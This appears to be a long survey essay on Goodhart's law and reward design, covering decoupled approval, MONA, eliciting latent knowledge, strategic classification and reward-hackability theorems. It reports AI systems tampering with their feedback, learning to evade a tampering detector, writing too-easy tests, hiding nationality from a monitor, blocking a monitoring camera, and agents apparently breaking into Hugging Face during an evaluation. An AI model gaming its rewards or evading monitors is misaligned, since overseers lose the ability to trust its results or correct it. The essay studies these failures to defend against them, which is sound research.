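The exchange test is awkward to apply here because the target refers to something inside the optimiser. One predictive model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. The designer can count the original model as part of the target and exchange only the planner, but the new planner's target then depends on what the old model can represent. Otherwise, the designer has to write a new translation of beliefs for each new model.

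In principle, a target defined over observations can avoid rewarding changes to the measurement if it uses the whole history of observations and actions. If some fixed plan reliably completes the task, the target can reward only that plan. But a designer who already knows the plan could program it directly.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the system can influence all its feedback. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that reflects the action's long-term consequences. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

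Suppose a useful action deserves an approval score of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next recorded score. If the system is scored on the action it has just taken, the useful action gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now suppose the system is instead scored on a separately chosen action, and it tampers 20% of the time. Tampering then adds 2 on average to the score of either action. The useful action gets 3 on average and tampering gets 2, so the system learns to prefer the useful action.

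This works because the corruption adds the same amount whatever the question. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this condition, policy gradients, a common learning method, produce the same average update as they would with uncorrupted approval. A version of Q-learning, another method, converges to the actions the supervisor prefers.

They acknowledge that the condition is too strong for many real settings. If tampering adds 10 only when the system asks about tampering, the useful action scores 1 and tampering scores 2. With a tampering rate below 10%, the useful action would still score higher. Decoupling may therefore protect a system only if it rarely tampers to begin with.

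Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores its feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
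| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with feedback the agent couldn't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent moves them by accident. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients had the same rate.

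Relying on a penalty is dangerous because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent that hadn't trained against it, but after training against it, an agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the reduction in tampering was already present without decoupling. The approval agents considered only the approval for their next action, so they had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards without any tampering, so the experiment tests whether the method removes the incentive to tamper, not whether human supervisors could supply approval that good. Each result is an average of only two training runs, although tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs for every method except ordinary learning.

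The table also works as an exchange test, because it includes the same approval scores with a learner that isn't decoupled. With that learner, tampering rises from 6% to 18% in one case and from 12% to 26% in the other. Decoupling is a property of the optimiser, not the target, so a team that adopts only the approval scores loses the protection. Unlike early stopping, decoupling doesn't depend on weak optimisation, since the guarantee for Q-learning holds at convergence.

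### MONA

Some tampering takes several steps, with an early action preparing for a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method developed at Google DeepMind that removes the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

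Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, so its recorded reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower recorded reward but better code. This held across ten training runs of each method. The setting was artificial, though, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve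 it.

The second experiment concerned loans. The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that income and expenses predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

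0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly this level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor that checked the summaries found almost nothing to penalise. When Farquhar and colleagues changed nothing but the nationality on the applications, only the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, because it had learned to convey nationality without mentioning it.

It's less clear that the monitor caused this concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still concealed it. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

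Both methods received the same rewards in these experiments, so Farquhar and colleagues in effect ran the exchange test. The short horizon failed the test, because the same rewards led to multi-step hacking when the optimiser had a longer horizon. In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid could block the camera that monitored it, and hacking also became more common as the horizon grew.

How the overseer forms the approval is another property of the target that matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, hacking returned even with the short horizon. The system was now being rewarded for its summaries' effect on a decision-maker it could influence.

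An outcome measure rewards any hidden way of changing what it records, as well as real improvements. An overseer's forecast doesn't reward a plan whose benefit the overseer can't see, but it does reward plans that merely look good. Using forecasts as the target seems to conflict with the advice to set targets on outcomes, but the better choice depends on whether the designer trusts the outcome measure more than the overseer's forecasts.

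MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top Go players. MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval of each action equalled that action's true long-term value under the best policy, but real overseers can't provide such approval. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA.

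### How a target can refer to states of the world

A target defined over states needs a way to identify a fact such as "the diamond is in the goal area" inside a system whose internal language nobody designed. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this difficulty most clearly in 2021, as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes developers who train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures don't reveal the tampering, but the model may contain information about it, since that information can help predict what the cameras will show. The problem is to train the model to report the tampering.

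The natural approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions, on cases where people know the answer. If the cameras were working in all 1,000 training cases, a reporter that answers from the model's internal representation of what happened gets every case right, and so does one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. More cases of the same kind can't distinguish the two reporters, but they give opposite answers when the cameras are wrong. Adding cases of known tampering helps only with the kinds of tampering that people can recognise.

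If developers then use the reporter's answers as a target, those answers become another measurement that an optimiser can exploit. A plan that misleads the reporter scores as well as a plan that does what the designer wants. Hibbard's proposal has the same problem, because a reward function over beliefs has to interpret those beliefs correctly where nobody can check them.

*Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* points out that a language model's ordinary answers may not match what it knows, because it produces likely continuations of text. For example, it could state in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish. Burns, Ye and colleagues instead searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that behaves consistently when someone negates a statement. Truth has that property, but so does "what a typical person would believe", so consistency alone can't distinguish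 the two.

GreaterWrong's *eliciting latent knowledge* lists work up to a May 2025 post by David Matolcsi on obstacles in ARC's agenda, but no method appears to have solved the general problem by 2026. A partial solution could still be valuable. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* announced a talk in which Christiano planned to argue that success in only the most straightforward cases, where there is little doubt what the model knows or how to describe it, would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. Checking whether a camera has been covered may be such a case, but judging whether a community is better off probably isn't, even with every sensor working.

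## Targets that other agents cannot cheaply game

Protection against adversarial Goodhart failure depends on how hard it is for other agents, whether people or AI systems, to get a high score that the goal doesn't justify. For example, a school that wants its pupils admitted can mislead the tutor without tampering with the examiners' database, by choosing which pupils to enter or drilling them on likely questions.

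### Hijacked selection and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant separate adversarial cases by whether the designer has given the agent an incentive. In the case they call adversarial misalignment, the designer has given none, but the agent has its own goal, W, and knows which target the designer will use. If that target is M = G + X, where G is the designer's goal and X is the error, the agent can keep only the options where W × X is high before the designer sees them.

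Suppose an agency decides which applicants to put forward to the tutor. W is how far an applicant's fee to the agency is above or below average, and X is how far his mark overstates or understates his understanding. The product is high if both are high or both are low, so the applicants on the agency's list pay no more on average than the rest. An auditor who compared average fees would find nothing wrong. But when the tutor picks the highest marks, he drops most of the applicants with a low X, and those who remain tend to pay high fees. (Manheim and Garrabrant say that W and W × X are uncorrelated whenever X is normally distributed, but X also has to average zero.)

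The agency also worsens the tutor's own results without changing anyone's mark. Its list favours large errors in both directions, which makes regressional failure worse. Suppose G, W and X are independent and normal with variance 1, and the agency puts forward the top tenth of applicants by W × X. The error variance on its list is then about 2.3 instead of 1, and the correlation between marks and understanding falls from 0.71 to 0.55.

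In a cobra effect, the designer causes the harm by rewarding the agent for raising M, which changes the agent's goal from W to W + M. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, the agent acts on a cause of M that the designer ignored because it had never varied. Cobra farming was such a cause, since nobody had farmed cobras before the reward. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises M only by selecting cases. For example, a school paid for a high average mark could enter only the pupils who did best in a practice exam, some of whom were just lucky.

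An adversary can therefore use any of the other three failures, by selecting for error, pushing the target into a range where it no longer tracks the goal, or raising the measure directly. It will usually choose whichever takes the least money or effort. If ten extra marks cost £50 through selective entry, £200 through coaching and £5,000 through bribery, making bribery ten times as expensive won't help, because selective entry still costs £50. A designer can ask how common each kind of error is when there is no adversary, but otherwise has to find the error that is easiest to exploit, even if it has never occurred before.

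### A high cost of faking

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and assumes that the changes don't make anyone better qualified. In the paper's example, children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could admit pupils by the number of books at home. Parents could then fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

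A contestant fakes only if he gains more than he spends on faking. Suppose a school admits families by how many books they own, and wants those that owned more than 100 before they heard of the rule. A place is worth £1,000 to every family, and a book costs £10. If the school sets the cutoff at 200 books, a family with x books, where x is below 200, has to spend £10 × (200 − x) to qualify. This is less than £1,000 only if x is above 100, so the school admits exactly the families it wants.

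The higher cutoff makes qualified families waste money. A family with 150 books has to spend £500 on 50 more, although the school already wanted to admit it. The cutoff also works only if families pay similar prices for books. A family that can buy them for £5 each gets in as long as it already owns one book.

Making a score hard to fake is most useful when faking is harder for people who lack the quality the designer wants. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that if people with more of the quality always find it easier to raise their score a little further, the designer can in principle infer everyone's true quality, even though everyone has an incentive to inflate their score. A barrier that is the same for everyone, such as the price of a book, doesn't have this advantage.

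The designer also has to know the costs, as Hardt and colleagues assume. They give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the books a family needs minus the value of those it has. They also prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding rules that are only locally optimal. Both intractability results rely on standard unproved assumptions in complexity theory and concern the worst case, so a particular problem may be much easier.

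A rough estimate of what agents would lose by changing each feature can be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malware defeats his purpose. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of what they would lose were wrong.

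In other settings the cost of gaming is unclear. The US government pays health insurers according to the diagnoses they report, using a public formula. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, say that false extra diagnoses cost taxpayers over $12 billion a year, although the government spent $100.7 million on audits in 2023. Penalties are so rare that it is hard to tell what a false diagnosis costs an insurer.

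They model an insurer whose patients have a true diagnosis rate d\*. The insurer chooses the reported rate d that maximises

d − λ(d − d\*)²,

where λ measures its reluctance to game. The best choice is d = d\* + 1/(2λ). An insurer with λ = 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%. One with λ = 30 and a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. The second insurer games less, but looks worse because its patients are sicker.

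Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate alone can't determine λ, because the true rate is unknown. However, a regulator who compares what insurers report for similar patients can rank the insurers by λ, if the records contain every relevant difference between patients. In real Medicare claims, their ranking correlated with the share of for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers suspect of driving false diagnoses. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the highest-ranked insurers were cheating.

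### Low weight on features that agents can move

A designer can also reduce the reward for gaming. Suppose a tutor awards scholarships and wants each award to match the applicant's understanding, G. He sets

award = β × mark + a constant,

where β is the weight on marks. Applicants who know this inflate their marks in proportion to β, so

mark = G + mβγ.

Here γ is the applicant's gaming ability and m is how easy marks are to manipulate in general. Frankel and Kartik use this model to find the best β. If G and γ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the constant is 0, the average squared difference between award and understanding is

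(1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

The term (1 − β)² is the loss from giving too little credit for real differences. The other term is the loss from gaming, which rises steeply with β because people inflate their marks more when the weight is higher, and a larger share of that inflation passes into the awards.

A naive tutor looks at marks from before the scholarship existed, when they matched understanding exactly, and sets the weight β to 1. People then start gaming the marks, and with m = 1, a regression on the new marks gives a weight of 0.5. When he adopts that weight, people game less, and next year's regression gives 0.8. If he repeats this each year, the weight settles at about 0.68, where the regression returns the weight already in use, but the loss is lowest at about 0.59.

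| Weight on marks | Loss if nobody games | Loss with m = 1 | Loss with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.68 (repeated re-estimation) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.05 |
| 0.59 (best for m = 1) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| 0 (ignore marks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error, because 0.68 is the best fit to the marks he receives. The reduction in gaming more than makes up for that error. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive weight at which re-estimation could settle, whatever the correlation between understanding and gaming ability.

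In this example, committing to the lower weight reduces the loss by only 9%. The gain can be much larger if the best applicants game least. For some parameter values, re-estimation does little better than ignoring marks, while the best weight gives nearly perfect awards.

The tutor has to keep his promise. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their marks gives 0.74, and switching to that weight would make this year's awards more accurate. But if applicants expect him to switch, they will game more. A college that competes with many others may also have no reason to keep its weight low, because its own rule hardly affects how much applicants prepare for a test that every college uses.

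Protection against regressional failure conflicts here with protection against gaming. The shrinkage formula for regressional failure gives the weight that best fits the data, and any lower weight makes predictions from those data worse. But the tutor should use a lower weight to protect against gaming. If nobody would have gamed, a weight of 0.59 adds a loss of 0.17 with no benefit.

The advice depends on what the designer wants. A college may value the ability to prepare for tests because it also helps with later courses. In this example, if that ability makes up more than 38% of what the college wants to measure, the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one. A designer who values effort for its own sake may also prefer a higher weight. If all applicants had the same gaming ability, the tutor could subtract the same inflation from every mark without losing any information.

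The model also concerns the size of an award. A tutor who admits the applicant with the highest mark can't discourage gaming by multiplying every mark by 0.59, because the ranking and the prize stay the same. He has to make the prize smaller or move weight to another feature. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of a person's credit history relative to how much of their credit they are using, if the length is harder to manipulate.

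### Randomness and noise

Raising the cutoff doesn't prevent gaming when applicants can afford to reach the highest possible score. If a study holds at most 1,000 books and each costs £1, a school can't set any cutoff that keeps out a family that already owns one book and values a place at £1,000, because the family would need to spend at most £999.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show how randomness can help against gaming. In their example, a tutor selects from applicants of whom half are qualified and have a score of 2. The other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. They can fake a score of 2, which lowers their payoff by 0.5, while admission raises it by 1. If the tutor admits everyone who scores 2, all the unqualified applicants fake their scores and he is right about only half the applicants. He is also right about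 only half if he admits everyone or no one.

Suppose the tutor instead admits everyone who scores 2 and tosses a coin for everyone who scores 1. Faking now raises an unqualified applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, but the benefit exactly equals the cost of faking, so nobody gains by it. The tutor is right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

The tutor must also promise to follow this rule, because once nobody has faked, the tutor can see who is unqualified and would rather reject them all. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule beats every fixed rule, the designer has a similar incentive to abandon the random rule.

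Noise in the scores can have the same effect without a promise. Suppose the exam gives an unqualified applicant a score of 2 half the time. As before, faking raises his chance of admission by only 50 percentage points, so he doesn't fake. The tutor can admit everyone who scores 2 and be right 75% of the time. The tutor has no reason to change this rule, because he can't tell which applicants were lucky. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest limiting the information that institutions receive, which is easier than making them ignore it.

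The amount of noise has to be right. In this example, an exam that misjudges a random 25% of all applicants also removes the incentive to fake and gives 75% accuracy. If it misjudges only 20%, faking raises the chance of admission by 60 percentage points, so every unqualified applicant fakes and accuracy falls to 50%.

Reducing noise can therefore make a target worse. Suppose the tutor sets three papers, each of which independently misjudges 25% of applicants, and goes by the majority. This protects well against regressional failure, since he misjudges only 16% of honest applicants. But if cramming costs 0.5 and works for all three papers, it now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of admission by 69 points. All unqualified applicants then cram, and accuracy falls to 50%. If applicants are honest, noise only does harm, because without it the tutor could judge all of them correctly.

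Noise may also make a rule fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups, one of which can fake more easily than the other. If the difference isn't too large, the cutoff with the best overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group finds faking easier or harder. With enough noise, nobody fakes, so the rule is equally accurate for both groups, and overall accuracy can rise too. These results apply to a single feature and particular distributions.

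Randomness gives little protection against people who can try repeatedly. An unqualified applicant who can apply four times has a 94% chance of getting in if the tutor tosses a new coin each time.

### Secrecy and choosing the measure afterwards

People can't target a metric they don't know. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) argues that secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not the metric, because the safest way to score well is then to pursue the goal. If they don't understand the goal either, rewards seem arbitrary and don't motivate anyone.

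Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, and that the public may have good reasons to demand openness. Suppose a tutor secretly admits applicants on one of 16 yes-or-no features. Someone who can submit trial applications can identify the feature with four of them, by including half of the remaining candidate features each time. Manheim therefore recommends secrecy mainly for metrics that a designer uses once and then replaces, like exam questions. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, secrecy is likely to fail against a superintelligent adversary.

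A designer can also choose part of the metric after people have acted, so nobody can leak it beforehand. For example, he could publish a list of measures in advance and set their weights at the end of the year. But he could then favour his friends, and people would get feedback too late to learn from it. Manheim suggests letting someone who isn't directly involved choose, or setting the weights randomly by a procedure the designer fixes in advance.

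### Several measures, or one very simple one

Using several measures makes gaming harder if each one requires separate cheating. Suppose an applicant can buy extra marks for £10 each. Raising his average by one mark costs £10 with one exam and £40 with four. If a single leaked answer book covers all four exams, the extra exams add almost no protection. Manheim makes the same point about testing pupils in more subjects when they cheat. He adds that the designer has to work out how people could game each new measure, and that a complicated mixture of measures may leave honest people unsure what to aim for.

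*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests the opposite: choose a target so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything. Garrabrant's example is a search for a plan to reach Mars. If the search is complicated, an adversary within it might propose building a superintelligence that gets people to Mars and then kills them. If the target is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan with such an addition may be rejected for a faster one without it.

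The idea fails if the harmful addition takes no extra time or makes the plan faster. Garrabrant expects the fastest plan to include acceleration that people can't survive, so extremal failure would still kill the travellers. A single simple measure is also a poor choice when an adversary controls it directly, as applicants control the number of books they own.

### Manheim's advice on designing metrics

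Manheim recommends that designers start with the system and its causes, then agree on the goals and on what the metric needs, such as low cost, quick feedback, fairness or resistance to manipulation. They should list possible measures only after these steps, noting what each one leaves out. Before using a metric, they should imagine how people will game it, which Manheim calls pre-gaming, and plan regular reviews.

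Pre-gaming, or working out in advance how people might game a measure, can lead to too many rules. For example, a school that measures teachers' hours in class may expect them to spend less time preparing lessons. If it then sets required hours for preparation and every other useful activity, good teachers can no longer decide how best to use their time. When gaming leaves traces, monitoring those can be simpler. Pushy selling, for instance, may raise this month's sales but reduce repeat purchases, which a company can track.

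Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest score, adding human judgement, and using a metric only to find problems, with no rewards attached. All of these have failed at times. When the law limits crews' working hours, airlines try to schedule them as close to the limit as possible. Staff who are rated by colleagues may try to win favour instead of working better. A reading check in British schools was meant to identify children who needed help, but officials then used it to judge teachers. A designer who promises to use a metric only for diagnosis may not be able to make later managers keep that promise.

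This advice is based on examples, not on trials comparing designs. It is most convincing where the models support it, as they do on randomness and the limits of secrecy. Manheim also says that the effort should match the stakes, and that having no metric is sometimes better than having a bad one.

### AI systems that respond to their scorers

Some AI systems already game the checks placed on them. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), a model learned in training to convey nationality in a way that the monitor missed. That setting was artificial, but a more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

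Neither result shows that a model had aims of its own, since ordinary training towards a high score could produce both. Keeping the scoring rule secret wouldn't necessarily have prevented them either, because a system in training can learn from its scores which answers do well.

A more capable system may also have a reason to look for a hidden rule if knowing it would raise the system's score. If several systems can share what they learn about a scorer, the designer has to assume each knows as much as the best-informed one.

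### When the adversary becomes more capable

Most of these protections depend on how capable the adversary is. Suppose faking costs a third as much in each example. The school that admits by books has to raise its cutoff from 200 to 400. The tutor who tosses coins has to admit five in six of the applicants who score 1, so his accuracy falls from 75% to 58%. The best weight on marks in the scholarship example falls from 0.59 to 0.33, and the loss rises from 0.29 to 0.56.

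A designer who doesn't notice the change does much worse. The old cutoff admits every family. Under the old coin toss, every unqualified applicant fakes, and accuracy returns to 50%. The old weight gives a loss of 1.26, so the tutor would do better to ignore marks.

Secrecy and pre-gaming require the designer to know or foresee something that the adversary can't work out. Noise helps only if the adversary can't remove it or keep trying until he gets lucky. Garrabrant's simple target needs an optimiser strong enough to find plans that beat the adversary's.

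A target that ignores everything the adversary can change works equally well however capable he is, provided that the designer knows what he can change. In the scholarship example, ignoring marks gives a loss of 1 however easy gaming becomes, but the tutor then learns nothing from the marks. A measure would also stay useful against a stronger adversary if people could raise it only by improving the outcome, or if the designer could prove it secure.

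## Whether one target can withstand all four failures

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that an adversary will fail, no matter how capable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such cases show that Goodhart's law has exceptions. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he argues that some concepts have a mathematical formulation robust enough to keep working under heavy optimisation. He calls such a formulation a True Name.

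### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. Its designers don't want the radio signal to reveal anything about the signals inside. If they only make sure the two are uncorrelated, an adversary may still extract information with more complicated statistics. If the two have zero mutual information, no adversary can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

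The correlation between X and Y is

(average of XY − average of X × average of Y) / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y).

It measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. In bits, it is the sum, over all pairs of values x and y, of

P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

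The sum is zero only if P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y) for every pair, which means that X and Y are independent.

Suppose the internal signal S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is R = S². The averages of S and of S × R are both 0, so the correlation between S and R is 0. But an adversary who receives R can tell whether S is 0. The mutual information between S and R is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify S.

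No calculation on R can yield more information about S than R contains. If the mutual information is zero, hearing the radio signal doesn't improve the adversary's best guess, however fast their computer is. The two targets also differ when the designer's search becomes stronger. A search for designs with zero correlation could return R = S², while a search for designs with zero mutual information can't return any design whose radio signal reveals anything about S.

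### The radio example under each of the four failures

If the designer knows all the probabilities, zero mutual information rules out regressional failure, because it means exactly that the radio signal reveals nothing. But he usually has to estimate them from data. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines tossing two fair coins three times each and getting heads, heads, tails from both. The estimated mutual information is 0.92 bits, but the true value is 0. More data would reduce this error, but the optimiser's curse still applies to a designer who tests thousands of devices and keeps the one with the lowest estimate.

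A very small leak can also do great damage. Suppose the device uses one 128-bit key, and each transmission has a one-in-a-million chance of broadcasting the whole key. The mutual information is only 0.000128 bits per transmission, and a test of 10,000 transmissions has a 99% chance of missing the leak. But an adversary who listens to a million transmissions has a 63% chance of getting the key.

Extremal failure can return if the designer tests the device at room temperature and the leak appears only when it overheats. A proof that covers every temperature would prevent this. Even with that proof, an exact maximiser whose only target is zero mutual information could leave the device switched off, because the target captures secrecy perfectly but omits the designer's other goal, a device that works.

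Causal failure returns if someone lowers the measured leak by moving the test antenna instead of shielding the device. The definition itself doesn't have this problem, because moving the antenna doesn't change what an adversary elsewhere can receive.

Against an adversary, the guarantee covers only the channel in the designer's model. Another commenter points out that two signals can together reveal a secret even if neither reveals anything about it alone. Let the key K and the electricity use E be independent random bits, and let the radio signal R be 1 when K and E differ and 0 when they match. R and E each have zero mutual information with K, but someone who observes both can work out K exactly. The designer therefore has to consider everything the adversary can observe jointly, including outputs the designer may not have thought of, such as vibration.

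A commenter who accepts much of this criticism argues that the definition is still useful when the model may be wrong, because it gives the designer something definite to prove. If information leaks despite the proof, one of the stated assumptions must be false, so the designer knows to check them.

### Whether an approximate target is good enough

The commenter with the coins also argues that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth replies that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose the target M is within ε of the goal G for every option. If m is the option with the highest target value and g is the best option, then

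G(m) ≥ M(m) − ε ≥ M(g) − ε ≥ G(g) − 2ε.

As with the rounded exam marks, the highest-scoring option is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many options there are.

This is a good reason to think that some inexact targets can withstand any amount of pressure. But the condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every action. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the target was exactly right for 999 of them and still ranked the worst action first. Near-zero mutual information doesn't meet the condition either if the goal is to keep the key secret, as the example of the rare broadcast shows.

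Wentworth adds that designing a good system is easier than checking an arbitrary one. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely write programs that do. An engineer can likewise build a device with a provably small leak without estimating the leak of an unknown device. The commenter objects that engineers know a physical device only through a finite number of observations, whereas a programmer can read the whole program. This objection seems stronger for a trained AI system than for a metal box, because engineers know a good deal about how radio shielding works.

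### Whether the important concepts have True Names

Wentworth also tells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. He says competitive markets and reputation systems mostly solved this problem without anyone defining a good nail. He calls such a system a pointer to the value of nails, and hopes someone can find a similar pointer to human values.

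A commenter replies that the market could fail if factory owners became clever enough or buyers irrational enough. Wentworth accepts this, but says the mathematical theory of markets identifies the conditions under which the pointer breaks down. Nails are also a fairly easy case, because a buyer soon finds out whether a nail holds.

Other commenters doubt that the concepts needed for AI have exact formulations. One asks what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be. The same commenter notes that physicists had equations for protein folding, but researchers still needed AlphaFold, an AI system, to make useful predictions. Another argues that people's preferences are inconsistent and depend on a lifetime of experience, so even a rule for deriving an AI's instructions from them may be complicated.

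Wentworth answers that concepts tend to look messy until somebody finds the right formulation, and gives force, temperature and probability as examples. These examples show that vague ideas can become exact, but because all three are successes, they can't show how often such searches succeed. An exact definition also doesn't prevent someone from manipulating the measurement. Physicists have an excellent definition of temperature, but anyone can still make a thermostat misread the temperature of a room by holding a match to it.

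Wentworth's demanding test for a True Name requires both proof and experiment to show that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information comes close to meeting this test as a definition of secrecy. He doesn't claim to have a formulation of human values that meets it.

### How rarely two reward functions are interchangeable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising one reward function can never make things worse according to another. They call a target and a goal hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

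In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The target gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, this target is unhackable. A target that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the better target becomes hackable if the robot can randomise its actions. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the target and the goal, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the target and 1 on the goal. The first option therefore scores higher on the target, but the owner would prefer the second.

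Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the robot can choose freely among probabilities. Unless one of the reward functions gives every policy the same value, the pair is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and two such sums agree on every comparison within a region only if they increase in the same direction. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since each of those sets still contains such a region.

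An earlier claim was that any finite list of policies has an unhackable target that differs from the goal and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding a condition that excludes some very simple lists. With just two policies, for example, a target can rank them as the goal does, tie them or reverse their order. Only the reversal is both different from the goal and non-constant, and it is hackable.

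These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, because one reversal of any size makes a pair hackable. Suppose the target gives the kitchen 0.9 instead of 0. Cleaning the attic 95% of the time now scores 0.95 on the target, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0.9, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen. The pair is hackable, but an exact maximiser still achieves the best possible result by cleaning all three rooms.

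Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. But they conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in which hacking occurs only if maximising the target does worse on the goal than a reference policy. The target that gives the kitchen 0.9 can't be hacked under this definition, because maximising it means cleaning every room, and no reference policy does better than that.

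Wentworth's claim is consistent with the theorem. A True Name of the whole goal would rank every policy as the goal does, and the theorem allows exactly that case. The theorem also doesn't cover his example, because it assumes an average reward and mutual information isn't one. A device that always broadcasts a secret bit leaks one bit, and so does a device that always broadcasts the opposite. A device that chooses between the two by a hidden coin toss each time leaks nothing, even though the average of the two scores is one bit.

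### The right goal with a wrong model of the world

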